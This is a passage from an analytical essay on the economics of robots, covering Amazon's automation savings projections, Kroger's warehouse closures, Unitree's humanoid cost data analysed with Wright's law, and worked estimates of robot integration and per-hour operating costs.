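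Amazon gave no reason in the note. Faster development also makes it cheaper to drop a design, so one cancellation isn't much evidence against warehouse robots in general. But it means a robot that works in a real warehouse and has an announced role in the company's plans may still be an experiment.

### What Amazon expects to save

The best-known figures on Amazon's robots come from internal documents that the Times described in October 2025. Amazon's automation team expected the company to avoid more than 160,000 hires in the United States by 2027, which would save about 30 cents on each item it picks, packs and delivers. The team estimated that the plan would cost less than $10 billion and save a total of $12.6 billion from 2025 to 2027. Its ultimate goal was to automate 75% of operations.

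The projected savings roughly match the full cost of employing the people Amazon would avoid hiring. If the number of avoided jobs rises steadily from zero to 160,000 over three years, Amazon saves 240,000 years of work, and $12.6 billion is about $52,500 per year of work. Pay at Shreveport starts at $19.50 an hour, or about $40,600 for a full-time year, and an employer also pays for benefits, payroll taxes and recruitment. The savings average $4.2 billion a year, or about 0.01% of US GDP, so even if the largest operator of warehouse robots achieved all of them, they would hardly show in national statistics.

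Executives told Amazon's board in 2024 that they hoped to sell twice as many products by 2033 without adding to the US workforce, which the Times translated into more than 600,000 fewer hires. Amazon has almost 1.2 million US employees, so doubling its sales with no change in productivity would take almost 1.2 million more. The Times's lower figure implies that Amazon would have needed far fewer than that even without the new robots, perhaps because many employees don't handle products or because larger operations need fewer people per item.

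Amazon's Shreveport warehouse, which opened in 2024, has about 1,000 robots and eight kinds of robotic system. Del Rey reports that soon after it opened, Amazon expected it to process orders 25% faster and cut the cost of serving customers by 25%. According to the documents, its workforce was a quarter smaller than it would have been without automation, and Amazon expected the gap to reach about half in 2026. Shreveport has some 2,000 employees, so it would have about 670 more without automation. More than 160 of its employees are robot technicians, who have better jobs that pay at least $24.45 an hour, but that is about one technician for every four jobs avoided through automation.

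Amazon planned to copy the design at about 40 sites by the end of 2027, including some existing warehouses. One of these, in Stone Mountain, Georgia, had roughly 4,000 workers. After the conversion, Amazon expected it to process 10% more items with up to 1,200 fewer people, which would raise output per worker by up to 57%. Amazon planned to shrink the workforce by not replacing workers who left, so nobody there would lose a job, but local people would find fewer vacancies.

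Amazon objected that the documents were incomplete. In Gizmodo's *Leaked Amazon Plans Say Robots Will Help It Avoid Hiring 600,000 Workers*, its spokeswoman, Kelly Nantel, said they seemed to reflect "the perspective of just one team" and not the company's overall hiring strategy. The objection has some merit, because a robotics team that wants a budget has good reason to promise large savings, and the team's projections leave out jobs that Amazon might create elsewhere with the money. Udit Madan, who runs Amazon's worldwide operations, gave new delivery depots in rural areas as an example. But Amazon does not seem to have disputed the figures themselves.

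### Checking the projections against 2026

In its response to the Times, Amazon also said it planned to hire 250,000 people for the 2025 holiday season. A year later it planned to hire more than 300,000, a record and a 20% increase (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon plans record 300k holiday hires*). In his letter, Jassy called Amazon one of the largest job creators in the country.

This is consistent with the projections, which compare Amazon's workforce with the one it would need without more robots. Amazon can hire more people every year and still hire 160,000 fewer than it would have otherwise. The documents include a prediction that Stone Mountain would rely more on temporary staff after its conversion, so record seasonal hiring could be part of the plan.

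A better test is whether Amazon's workforce grows more slowly than its sales. To sell twice as many units in 2033 as in 2024 with the same number of employees, Amazon has to increase units sold per employee by about 8% a year. In the third quarter of 2025, it sold 11% more units than a year earlier with 1.7% more employees, according to EcommerceBytes, or 9% more units per employee. It still had a little over 1.5 million employees at the end of the year.

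So Amazon was on course in 2025, but the measure is crude. It covers the whole company worldwide, including office staff and the cloud-computing business, and leaves out contractors and temporary workers. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from robots. It is a better guide to the direction of hiring than to whether Amazon will reach the 160,000.

Robots are also a small part of Amazon's investment. D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* that Amazon expected to spend $220 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, mostly for AI. Even if the whole cost of the automation plan fell in that year, it would be less than 5% of the total. Amazon may spend more on robots than the plan included, but it is still investing far more in data centres, even though it perhaps has more to gain from warehouse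 robots than any other firm.

### Kroger's robots and the shortage of orders

Kroger, one of the largest US supermarket chains, had a much worse experience. In 2018 it agreed to open as many as 20 automated warehouses in the United States with Ocado, a British online grocer that also builds them for other retailers. In Ocado's system, robots drive across the top of a huge grid of stacked crates, lift out the ones that contain a customer's groceries and take them to a picking station. As at Amazon, the main saving is that nobody has to walk around to find items.

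In November 2025 Kroger announced that it would close three of these warehouses, in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida, and take a charge of about $2.6 billion. It said it would instead send out more online orders from its ordinary shops, using delivery companies.

The most likely problem was too few orders. An automated warehouse costs nearly as much to own on a quiet day as on a busy one, so the cost per order falls only if there are many orders. A shop whose staff pick online orders can schedule fewer workers when demand is low, and it already has the building and the stock.

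Grocery warehouses have a harder time getting enough orders because their vans have to deliver milk and frozen peas within a few hours, so they can only serve customers nearby. Amazon can send a paperback several states away, which lets one warehouse serve a very large area. If too few people near a grocery warehouse shop online, better robots do little to help, and faster ones would leave the warehouse idle for more of the day.

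### How far warehouses resemble other workplaces

Amazon's results are good evidence of what robots can do in a workplace redesigned for them. The stowing robot has its own bright lights, standardized shelves, and a database of what should be in each bin. A person removes items it cannot handle before they reach it. Proteus, which can drive around people, has so far worked only in dock areas, though Reuters reported that Amazon plans to introduce a version for the rest of the warehouse in Europe in 2027. An electrician, by contrast, has to work in other people's houses as they are. Much of the better-paid physical work that McKinsey's researchers think robots cannot do yet also means working in places as they are.

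Amazon's volume also justifies spending an unusual amount on engineering, and its automation department has more than 3,000 employees. Amazon makes 14 billion stows a year, so saving one cent on each is worth $140 million. A retailer with a thousandth of the volume would save $140,000, which might pay for one engineer.

Robots are also easier to introduce when one company controls the workplace. Amazon owns the robots, the shelves and the stock records, and it decides how people work around them. If a slightly different shelf would make the robots faster, it can order new shelves and keep the whole benefit. On a building site, a dozen subcontractors may share the space, and a plasterer gains nothing from leaving the floor clear for the electrician's robot. Hospitals have a single management, but it can't standardize patients to suit robots.

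Other firms may not need to repeat all of Amazon's work. Daron Acemoglu told the Times that once Amazon finds a way to automate profitably, others will follow, and Jassy wrote that Amazon would explore building robots for other industrial customers and for consumers. Buyers would then share the cost of developing them. This should help most in places that already resemble a warehouse, such as parcel depots and stores of spare parts. But each buyer would still need enough work at each site to keep its robots busy. Kroger used a system that Ocado had already built and tested, and still closed three warehouses.

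## What it costs to build a robot, and how that falls with volume

Unitree, a Hangzhou company that makes four-legged and humanoid robots, sold shares to the public in August 2026. To do so, it had to publish how many robots it sells, at what price and at what profit. The humanoids it sold in the first nine months of 2025 cost an average of about RMB 62,000 (roughly $9,000) to build. That excludes what a buyer pays to install and run the robot. Unitree's accounts also provide a rare chance to check whether robots get cheaper as optimistic forecasts assume.

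### What is inside a humanoid

Most of a humanoid's joints have an actuator, which combines a motor, gears, sensors and control electronics. Robotics & Automation News reports that the US company Figure made more than 9,000 actuators while building about 350 robots. That is about 26 per robot, if few were spares.

Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, so most need a reducer, a compact set of gears that trades speed for force. With a ratio of 50 to 1, a motor that spins 3,000 times a minute turns the joint 60 times a minute with almost 50 times the force. Some designs instead use planetary roller screws in the legs, where small threaded rollers run around a threaded shaft and convert the motor's rotation into a straight push. These screws carry heavy loads in a small space, but only if the manufacturer grinds the threads very accurately.

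| Part | What it does | Overlap with cars and phones |
|---|---|---|
| Motors and reducers | Move the joints | Large, since suppliers to electric-car makers can produce many of them |
| Roller screws | Push heavy loads | Partial, since the machining resembles that of some car parts |
| Hands | Grip objects, using many tiny joints | Small |
| Cameras, motion sensors, laser rangefinders | Track the surroundings and the robot's balance | Large |
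| Force and touch sensors | Measure how hard the robot presses | Small |
| Battery | Powers the robot | Large for the cells, smaller for the pack |
| Computer | Runs the control software | Large for the chips |
| Assembly and testing | Joins the parts and finds faults | Small |

In China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026), the consultant Guo Tao estimated that electric-car supply chains can already provide more than half of a humanoid's core components. The overlap also attracts new suppliers. Shuanglin, a Chinese company that makes motors for adjusting car seats, has started making roller screws because it already knew how to machine threads and gears.

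Materials make up 80% of production costs across all of Unitree's products, factory workers' pay 8% and factory overheads 12%, according to its prospectus. If its humanoids have the same split, the RMB 62,000 consists of about RMB 50,000 of materials, RMB 5,000 of labour and RMB 7,000 of overheads. Actuators usually account for the largest share of the materials cost. If 25 actuators made up half of it, each would contain RMB 1,000 of materials, or about $145.

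Automating assembly completely would therefore save a manufacturer less than a tenth of a robot's cost. Unitree saves more by making parts itself. *What is the secret behind Unitree's high gross margins?* (Cheng, 2026) describes how the company designs its own motors, reducers and hands, uses many of the same modules in its four-legged robots, and contracts out circuit boards and plastic moulding. A rival that buys finished actuators also pays for the supplier's profit.

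### Wright's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described how the cost of an aeroplane fell as its maker built more of them. The usual form of his law, as in *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), is a power law:

C(x) = C₁ · x^(−b)

C₁ is the cost of the first unit, x is the number built so far, and b sets how fast the cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). For a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32. At that rate, a company whose first robot costs $100,000 would build its 1,024th, after ten doublings, for about $10,700. Another ten doublings would bring the cost to about $1,150, but the company would have to build more than a million robots to get there.

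Small differences in the learning rate matter a great deal over that many doublings.

| Learning rate | Cost after ten doublings, starting from $100,000 | Growth in cumulative output that halves the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $59,900 | about 11,700 times |
| 10% | $34,900 | 96 times |
| 20% | $10,700 | 8.6 times |
| 30% | $2,800 | 3.8 times |

The formula treats a robot as one product, but some of its parts have already been made in far larger numbers than others. Suppose a robot contains $5,000 of parts that carmakers also buy and $5,000 of parts that only robots use, all with a learning rate of 20%. Carmakers have already bought so many of the shared parts that even a million robots hardly add to the total. That makes the first robots cheaper, but it also means that building more robots barely lowers the price of the shared parts. After ten doublings of robot production, the robot-only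 parts cost about $540, but the shared ones still cost nearly $5,000. The whole robot gets 45% cheaper, where the simple formula would give 89%.

Engineers therefore often apply the law part by part when planning. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it only to components whose cost should fall with repetition, such as magnet modules. *The International Linear Collider Technical Design Report* (2013), which describes a proposed particle accelerator, uses a learning rate of 10% for the labour in one component and 5% for its materials.

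If materials are 80% of the cost, ten doublings at those two rates would take Unitree's humanoid from RMB 62,000 to about RMB 34,000. If every cost fell by 20% per doubling, the robot would cost less than RMB 7,000, close to the price of a good phone. I would not expect a machine with 25 motors to get that cheap unless materials become much cheaper or the design needs far less of them.

### How reliable the rates are

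Wright's aircraft had a learning rate of about 20%, and many forecasters assume that figure. The linear collider report gives a typical range of 4% to 7% for raw materials, and the collider's designers expected 5% to 15% for most of their components. The cost of Ford's Model T followed Wright's law "quite well", according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010).

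In 2013 Béla Nagy and co-authors tested six formulas on the past costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but a formula in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year did almost as well. The two gave similar results because production of most technologies grows at a fairly steady rate, so time and cumulative output rise together. If costs fall over twenty years of steady growth, it is hard to tell whether building more units caused the fall or research would have produced it anyway.

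Fitting Wright's law to past data can overstate how much volume lowers costs, and milk is an extreme case. In the data behind *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the cost of milk fell by about 2% a year over 78 years, while cumulative production grew by only 0.7% a year. Fitting Wright's law to those figures gives a learning rate of 83%, meaning that costs fall by 83% each time cumulative production doubles. It is implausible that dairy farmers would cut their costs that much if they doubled cumulative production within the next year. Better cows and machines are a more likely explanation for the decline.

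There is little evidence on how the cost of factory robots falls with volume. ARK Invest, an investment firm, has estimated a learning rate but has not published the data behind it. The figures given earlier allow a rough estimate. The world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9% last year, and their prices have fallen by about 3% a year. If cumulative production also grows by 9% a year, it doubles every eight years, during which prices fall by 22%. This is close to Wright's figure for aircraft, but the estimate combines a long-run price trend with one year's growth. It also uses prices, which include the maker's profit, and ignores improvements in what the robots can do.

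Humanoid costs are even harder to predict, because manufacturers have only just started selling the robots. According to *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021), the law holds only for technologies already on the market, and costs may rise before they get there.

### What Unitree's humanoids cost

Unitree's sales and prices for 2023 and 2024 come from Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* (2026). The gross margins, which are the share of the price left after production costs, come from Zheng's *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the share sale. The 2025 row below uses Unitree's full-year humanoid revenue of RMB 868 million, from Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026), and the company's three-year total of 5,632 humanoids sold, from China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to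 China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026).

| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price (RMB) | Gross margin | Cost to build (RMB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 593,400 | 87.7% | 73,000 |
| 2024 | 410 | 260,700 | 69.3% | 80,000 |
| 2025 | about 5,200 | 166,000 | 63.2% | 61,000 |

The cost of RMB 62,000 is calculated from the prospectus's price of RMB 167,600 and margin of 62.9% for the first nine months of 2025. Unitree also says it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids that year, which probably includes some it had not yet booked as sales.

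The price of a Unitree humanoid fell by 72% in two years, but the cost of building one fell by only 16%. Of the RMB 427,000 that came off the price, about RMB 12,000 came from cheaper production. The rest came out of Unitree's gross profit, which fell from about RMB 520,000 to RMB 105,000 per humanoid. The price fell mostly because humanoids were no longer scarce, so it overstates the progress in manufacturing them.

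Going from 5 to 5,632 robots takes about ten doublings. Over that range, Unitree's prices imply a learning rate of 12%, while its costs imply a rate of less than 2%. At 2% per doubling, Unitree would need more than 34 further doublings to halve its costs.

The cost figure is also unreliable, because its starting point is based on only five robots. If Unitree had built 20 machines before its accounts began, counting prototypes, there would be two fewer doublings. The cost of the first five robots also looks oddly low. All of them were the full-size H1, since Unitree did not launch the smaller and cheaper G1 until May 2024. The average cost rose in 2024 even though it then included the G1, so the H1 must have cost more to build that year than in 2023, perhaps because later buyers ordered more equipment with it. Unitree warned in the prospectus that the price and margin of the first five are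 not comparable with later years.

Leaving out 2023 gives a learning rate of about 7%, with the average cost falling from RMB 80,000 to RMB 61,000 over 3.8 doublings. This probably overstates learning, because by 2025 more of the robots were small. A smaller humanoid uses weaker motors, less metal and a smaller battery, so the average cost falls when customers switch to it, even if no model gets cheaper to build.

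Humanoid prices have always been hard to compare because the robots differ in size. *The NAO humanoid* (2008) announced a small laboratory robot at about €10,000, when another small one from Fujitsu cost around $50,000. China Daily's price list for 2026 starts with Noetix Robotics' Bumi at RMB 9,998. Unitree's compact R1 starts at RMB 26,900, and Astribot's T1, for industrial use, starts at RMB 89,900. Leju's Kuavo robots sold for an average of RMB 308,100 in 2025, about 31 times the Bumi's price, but the statistics count all of these robots as humanoids.

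The estimated learning rate also depends on which robots are counted. When Unitree built its first humanoid, it had already sold thousands of four-legged robots with similar joint drives and batteries. If all its robots since the start of 2022 are included, the cumulative total doubled only 2.9 times between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and the same fall in cost gives a learning rate of 6%.

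### A better record from four-legged robots

Unitree's four-legged robots are a fairer test because the company has sold tens of thousands of them. It sold 2,403 in 2022 at an average price of RMB 38,600, and 17,946 in the first nine months of 2025 at an average of RMB 27,200. The margins in its prospectus imply that the cost per robot fell 46%, from about RMB 22,300 to RMB 12,100.

That is 3.7 doublings counting from the start of 2022, which gives a learning rate of 15%. Unitree had been selling quadrupeds since 2017, so the real number of doublings is lower and the learning rate is higher. If it had sold 3,000 before 2022, the rate would be 21%.

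The mix of quadruped models also changed. Some are toys for enthusiasts that sell for less than RMB 10,000, and others inspect power stations. But the quadruped pattern is more believable than the humanoid one because quadruped costs fell faster than prices, so Unitree's margin on them grew, while humanoid prices fell much faster than costs. This suggests that legged robots can have a learning rate of 15% to 20% once a company makes them in quantity. It is uncertain whether humanoids will match this rate, since they have more joints and, according to the prospectus, materials make up a larger share of their cost.

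Competition could bring humanoid prices down further even without cheaper production. Cheng puts the gross margin of UBTech, a Chinese rival of Unitree, at about 30%. At that margin, Unitree's 2025 humanoid would have sold for RMB 88,000, little more than half its actual price.

That seems to be happening. Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026), a Chinese analysis of Unitree's latest results, calculates that the company's margin across all products fell from 58.4% to 50.6% during the first three quarters of 2026. Zhang (2026), in *宇树科技Q3营收同比增长69.93%，扣非净利润下降17.42%，研发费用激增249.58%*, reports that production costs rose by 78% in the first nine months while revenue rose by 56%. Unitree shipped more than 7,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, on total revenue of RMB 1.15 billion. If humanoids made up 52% of revenue, as in 2025, their average price was about RMB 85,000.

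A robot's price also has to cover research and selling. In those nine months Unitree spent RMB 836 million on making its products and RMB 493 million on research and selling. These last two costs would fall quickly per robot if sales grew and spending on them stayed the same, but Unitree more than doubled its spending on both.

### EngineAI and Figure

Other makers publish less about their costs. Zhao Tongyang, the chief executive of EngineAI in Shenzhen, said in August 2026 that a humanoid that can do practical work now costs less than RMB 100,000, down from more than RMB 1 million three years earlier. TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026) adds that he meant robots for factories and homes, not cheap toys.

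At a learning rate of 20%, a 90% fall in three years would require cumulative production to double more than ten times. But Unitree was already building a full-size humanoid for RMB 73,000 in 2023, so not every maker had to spend RMB 1 million then. Zhao may have compared an old selling price to a new production cost, or a machine with elaborate hands to a simpler one. The current figure of RMB 100,000 is easier to believe than the fall, because it is in the same range as Unitree's costs and Astribot's price.

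Figure said its factory went from building one robot a day to one an hour in less than 120 days. It had built about 350 robots by the time of the announcement. At 24 a day, that many would take about 15 days, so the factory could not have been running at that rate for long.

Figure also said that more than 80% of its robots passed all tests at the first attempt, a measure called first-pass yield. Almost one in five might therefore need repair before leaving the factory. The battery line had a much higher yield, at 99.3%, but a machine with more parts is more likely to have a faulty one. If each of 25 actuators had a 99.3% chance of being sound, only 84% of robots would have no faulty actuator, and faults in the hands or wiring would lower the yield further. If repairing a failed robot costs a fifth as much as building one, raising the yield from 80% to 95% cuts the average cost by only about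 3%.

### How many humanoids there are

Applying Wright's law requires a count of robots, and published counts differ. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists worldwide figures of more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research and 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, but also a Chinese industry alliance's figure of more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. Part of the difference may come from whether each source counts two-armed machines on wheels as humanoids. Unitree excludes them from its own total.

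Counterpoint recorded another 16,000 shipments in the third quarter, about 45% more than the quarterly average for the first half. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* put the total for the year so far at more than 38,000. The research firm GGII counted 14,400 shipments in China in 2025 and expected output to pass 100,000 in 2026. By Counterpoint's count, makers would have to ship 62,000 in the fourth quarter to reach 100,000.

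Even so, output is growing very fast. Adding GGII's 2025 figure to Counterpoint's for 2026 gives a total of about 52,000 robots, which means the total has nearly doubled twice in nine months. Costs should have fallen by about a third since the end of 2025 if the learning rate is 20%, or by about an eighth if it is 7%.

Each doubling of cumulative output will take longer as the total grows. Zhang reports that the bank JPMorgan raised its forecast for Unitree's humanoid sales in 2028 from 41,600 to 111,600, and Unitree's expected share of the world market from 8% to 21%. Both forecasts imply a world market of 520,000 to 530,000 that year, so nearly all of the increase comes from Unitree's larger expected share. If the market grew steadily to that size, cumulative output would double about three and a half times between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. Costs would fall by 22% at a learning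 rate of 7%, or by 54% at 20%.

### Parts, magnets and tariffs

Precision parts may not get cheaper as fast as the rest of the robot. Roller screws have to be ground slowly on expensive machines, so a supplier must buy more machines to double its output. If orders for humanoids rise faster than suppliers can add machines, the price of screws will go up for a while, even if it falls in the long run. Shuanglin's entry is a sign that other suppliers will compete for those orders. Designers can also avoid roller screws by using geared motors throughout, as many do.

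The motors need strong permanent magnets, usually containing the rare-earth metal neodymium. China makes about nine tenths of the world's supply, and in April 2025 it began to require export licences for some types. Electric cars and wind turbines use the same magnets in far larger amounts, so buying more magnets does little to lower the price robot makers pay. For a maker outside China, late delivery is probably a greater risk than price, because a robot missing even one of its 25 actuators can't be shipped.

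Most of the industry's experience is also in China. Chinese makers shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). The US companies Figure and Agility Robotics shipped about 150 each in 2025, according to Gasgoo, and Tesla had not yet sold its humanoid to the public. A US company can benefit from Chinese experience by buying Chinese parts. If a government prevents this, or the company chooses other suppliers for safety, its robots cost much more to build at first.

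A 25% tariff on the whole robot cancels the cost reduction from one doubling of cumulative production at a learning rate of 20%, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. At a learning rate of 7%, it cancels the reduction from about three doublings. Robots could therefore keep getting cheaper in Shenzhen for years while American buyers see little change in price.

### Who is buying

The fall in cost also depends on demand for the next 50,000 robots. Yang (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, reports that more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research, education and the collection of training data. Another 19% guided visitors or served shoppers. Only 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing, about 4,000 robots in total, compared with the 600,000 industrial robots that factories install in a year. Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报* (2026)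 likewise reports that Unitree's robots go mainly to shows and research and are not yet used in production on a large scale.

In the third quarter, most of the growth came from robots that serve the public in parks, shops and other venues, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). These sales help pay for factories and give manufacturers experience. But a shopping centre may want a humanoid mainly for its novelty, which will fade as more of them appear.

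Price alone doesn't explain why so few of these robots work in factories. Unitree's average price in 2025, about $24,000, was already within the $20,000 to $50,000 range at which McKinsey's researchers expected large-scale use, though this doesn't refute the threshold because Unitree's robots are smaller and less capable than the ones McKinsey had in mind. Hu (2026), in *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%*, reports that Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, named technology and market acceptance as limits alongside cost. In line with that view, Unitree plans to spend RMB 2.02 billion from its share sale on the models that control its robots and RMB 624 million on a new factory.

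There are signs of industrial demand. Yang reports that AGIBOT, the largest maker in the first half, has groups of robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. UBTech, whose customers are mostly manufacturers, raised its 2026 delivery target for its factory humanoid from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. If industrial orders keep growing, they could replace research and display as the source of new doublings.

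Investors and officials are less sure. Z Finance cites a September Reuters report that Chinese regulators had informally slowed some humanoid makers' plans to sell shares, partly because they doubted that revenue from government-backed projects would last. Some brokers said they had received no such instruction. Unitree's stock of parts and unsold goods nearly tripled in the first nine months of 2026, to about RMB 1 billion. Zhang takes this as preparation for higher sales, and it may well be, with revenue growing at 70%. But a laboratory studying how robots walk may need only two or three, and a factory orders a second batch only if the first saved money.

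## What it costs to put a robot to work

An industrial robot comes as an arm and a controller. Before it can weld a car door, engineers must design the tool on the end of the arm, build a fixture that holds every door in the same position, put up a fence, program the robot and connect it to the machines on either side. These extra expenses are called the integration cost, and for factory arms they usually come to two or three times the price of the robot.

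### The rest of the bill

*Guidelines for accurate budgeting for industrial robot systems* (Soska, 2010) estimates that the robot itself accounts for about a quarter of the cost of getting it into production. One aerospace company that Soska worked with spent $400,000 on a system built around a $100,000 robot. His worksheets for buyers include the costs of foundations, compressed air, spare parts and operator training. He warned that some suppliers quote a low price for the robot and list essential parts as options, sometimes even the wrist.

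Other estimates are similar. According to Drives & Controls, the world market for industrial robots was worth $16.5 billion in 2018, or around $50 billion with software, peripherals and engineering, which makes the whole system about three times the price of the robot. Inbolt's *What are Integration Costs?* quotes a manager at the robot maker Yaskawa Motoman, whose rule of thumb is four to six times the price of the robot.

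The ratio of installed cost to the robot's price can also be much lower. *How Robots Will Redefine Competitiveness*, a Boston Consulting Group article by Zinser, Rose and Sirkin, described a light arm called the UR5 that cost $34,000, or about $50,000 installed. It could work next to people without a fence, and workers with no programming experience could set it up for a new task. A Californian tap maker with 72 employees used one to load a milling machine around the clock, and estimated that it recovered its money within a few months.

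The average cost of a complete spot-welding robot system in a US car plant fell from $182,000 in 2005 to $133,000 in 2014. Engineering costs fell from $81,000 to $46,000, which accounts for more than two thirds of the saving. A cheaper arm would have helped less. If the arm makes up a quarter of the system's cost, halving its price cuts the total by only 12.5%.

The table uses cost shares from *Industrial Robot Integration*, a supplier's guide. The last column shows roughly what a company can reuse when it installs the same system again.

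| Item | Share of system cost | Does the buyer pay again at the next site? |
|---|---|---|
| Arm and controller | 25–35% | Yes |
| Tool on the end of the arm | 10–20% | For making it, but not for designing it |
| Fixtures and feeders that present the parts | 10–20% | Yes, and again if the product changes |
| Fences, scanners and emergency stops | 8–15% | Yes |
| Controls and links to other software | 10–15% | Little, if both sites run the same software |
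| Installation and testing | 15–20% | Yes, though it gets faster with practice |

Amazon can reuse the engineering it did for Shreveport at later sites, but a firm with one production line has to recover the whole engineering cost from one installation.

Training is also a recurring cost, because experienced staff leave and new staff need it. Downtime doesn't appear on any supplier's invoice, but it can cost more than the robot. If a line that earns $10,000 a day stops for five working days while engineers fit a robot, the owner loses $50,000.

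### Cost per useful hour

A buyer who wants to compare a robot with a worker needs the cost of an hour of equivalent work:

cost per useful hour = (capital per hour + maintenance + energy + supervision) ÷ output relative to a person

Capital per hour is the cost of buying and integrating the robot, divided by the hours it works over its life. The other costs in the brackets are also per hour of running. Output relative to a person is 0.5 if the robot does half as much acceptable work in an hour as a person.

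Suppose a robot costs $30,000, needs $30,000 of integration, and works 4,000 hours a year, or about two shifts, for three years. Capital comes to $60,000 over 12,000 hours, or $5 an hour. Maintenance at 10% of the initial cost is $6,000 a year, or $1.50 an hour. HowToRobot's *Robot price* puts yearly running costs at 10–12%, so this is at the low end. A supervisor who costs $30 an hour and looks after ten robots adds $3 an hour, and electricity adds about 3 cents. An hour's worth of human work therefore costs about $9.50 if the robot is as fast as a person, and about $19 if it is half as fast.

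Minevich cites JPMorgan's estimate that about two humanoids are currently needed to match one worker, so half a worker's output per robot is a reasonable starting point. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example, starting from half of human output | Cost per useful hour |
|---|---|
| None | $19 |
| Robot costs half as much | $16 |
| Robot is free | $13 |
| Robot works 8,000 hours a year | $13 |
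| One supervisor for 50 robots | $14 |
| One supervisor for two robots | $43 |
| Integration costs $90,000 | $32 |
| Robot matches human output | $9.50 |

Raising a robot's output from half of a person's to all of it saves more than getting the robot for free, because it halves every cost in the brackets, including supervision and integration. At $9.50 an hour before adjusting for output, the robot costs less than a $30-an-hour worker once it does about a third as much work. But if integration costs $90,000, bringing the system to four times the robot's price, as in Soska's estimate, a robot with half of a person's output costs more than the worker for the same work.

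The cost of supervising a robot depends on how often it needs help. At a 2025 trade fair, Agility Robotics showed its humanoid robot Digit moving 66 totes (plastic crates) an hour with a success rate of 98–100%, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025). A 2% failure rate means about 1.3 failures an hour. If a person needs five minutes to fix each one, that person can supervise nine robots.

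In *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop*, Edwards (2026) expects one person to supervise 50 or more robots if the robots request help only when something unusual happens. Edwards is chief technology officer of Plus One Robotics, which sells parcel-handling systems with this kind of supervision. When a person steers a robot directly, it takes nearly all of that operator's attention, so the buyer pays for both the robot and a worker at $30 an hour.

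$30,000 is also a low estimate for a machine that can do factory work. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* describes Unitree's cheap models as better suited to demonstrations and research, because they have limited safety features and can carry little. American buyers may also be unable to get Chinese prices. Edwards reports that the US communications regulator moved in 2026 to ban imports of Chinese humanoids on national security grounds.

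### Estimates of under $1 an hour

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, expects humanoids to cost far less than this eventually. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, he assumes that mass production cuts the price to $10,000 and that a robot then works day and night for three years. The hardware would cost about 40 cents an hour, maintenance at 33% of the purchase price each year would cost about the same, and electricity would add 3 cents. If the robot's price fell to $2,000, the total would be below 20 cents an hour.

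The table below starts from Todd's assumptions and replaces them one after another with those of the example.

| Assumptions, each row keeping the changes above it | Cost per useful hour |
|---|---|
| Todd's $10,000 robot | $0.79 |
| The robot costs $30,000 | $2.30 |
| Integration costs $30,000, and yearly maintenance is 10% of the total | $3.00 |
| The robot works 4,000 hours a year instead of 8,760 | $6.50 |
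| One supervisor looks after ten robots | $9.50 |
| The robot does half as much as a person | $19 |

The two estimates differ by a factor of 24. The robot's price accounts for a factor of about three, and the other assumptions together account for about eight. Todd expected that the computing needed to run the robot's AI would cost as much as $10 an hour at first but become negligible within six years as algorithms improved. The example also leaves out computing, so its estimate may be too low for a robot that relies on a large model.

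Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks. He assumes that it works around the clock, 168 hours a week, in place of a person who costs $30 an hour. The robot saves its purchase price in 1,000 hours, which would take 25 weeks if the factory had only 40 hours of work a week for it.

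In the example, the robot that produces half as much as a human replaces $15 of labour an hour and costs about $4.50 an hour to run and supervise, so it saves $10.50 an hour. Recovering $60,000 takes about 5,700 hours, or 17 months. At full human output, it takes seven months. Many firms would buy a machine that lasts three years and pays for itself in 17 months, so Binder's broader point that demand would be large holds under much less favourable assumptions.

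Todd and Binder both write about a future in which AI can do the mental part of physical jobs. Binder assumes this, and Todd says demand will probably be lower while robots still work badly. In that future, AI could also do much of the integration engineering, which was about a third of the cost of a welding system in 2014. But somebody would still have to build the fixtures, install the equipment, interrupt production, and supply enough parts for the robot to work all night.

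The range from $2 to more than $35 an hour that Minevich discusses has a similar explanation. *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a study by the consulting firm Roland Berger, projects the $2 operating rate. According to Minevich, this rate covers energy, software, network access and scheduled maintenance, but not buying or renting the robot. Maintenance and energy come to $1.53 in the example, so the $2 and $19 figures could both be for the same machine. The estimates above $35 come from early deployments with few working hours and a lot of supervision.

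### What Agility charges

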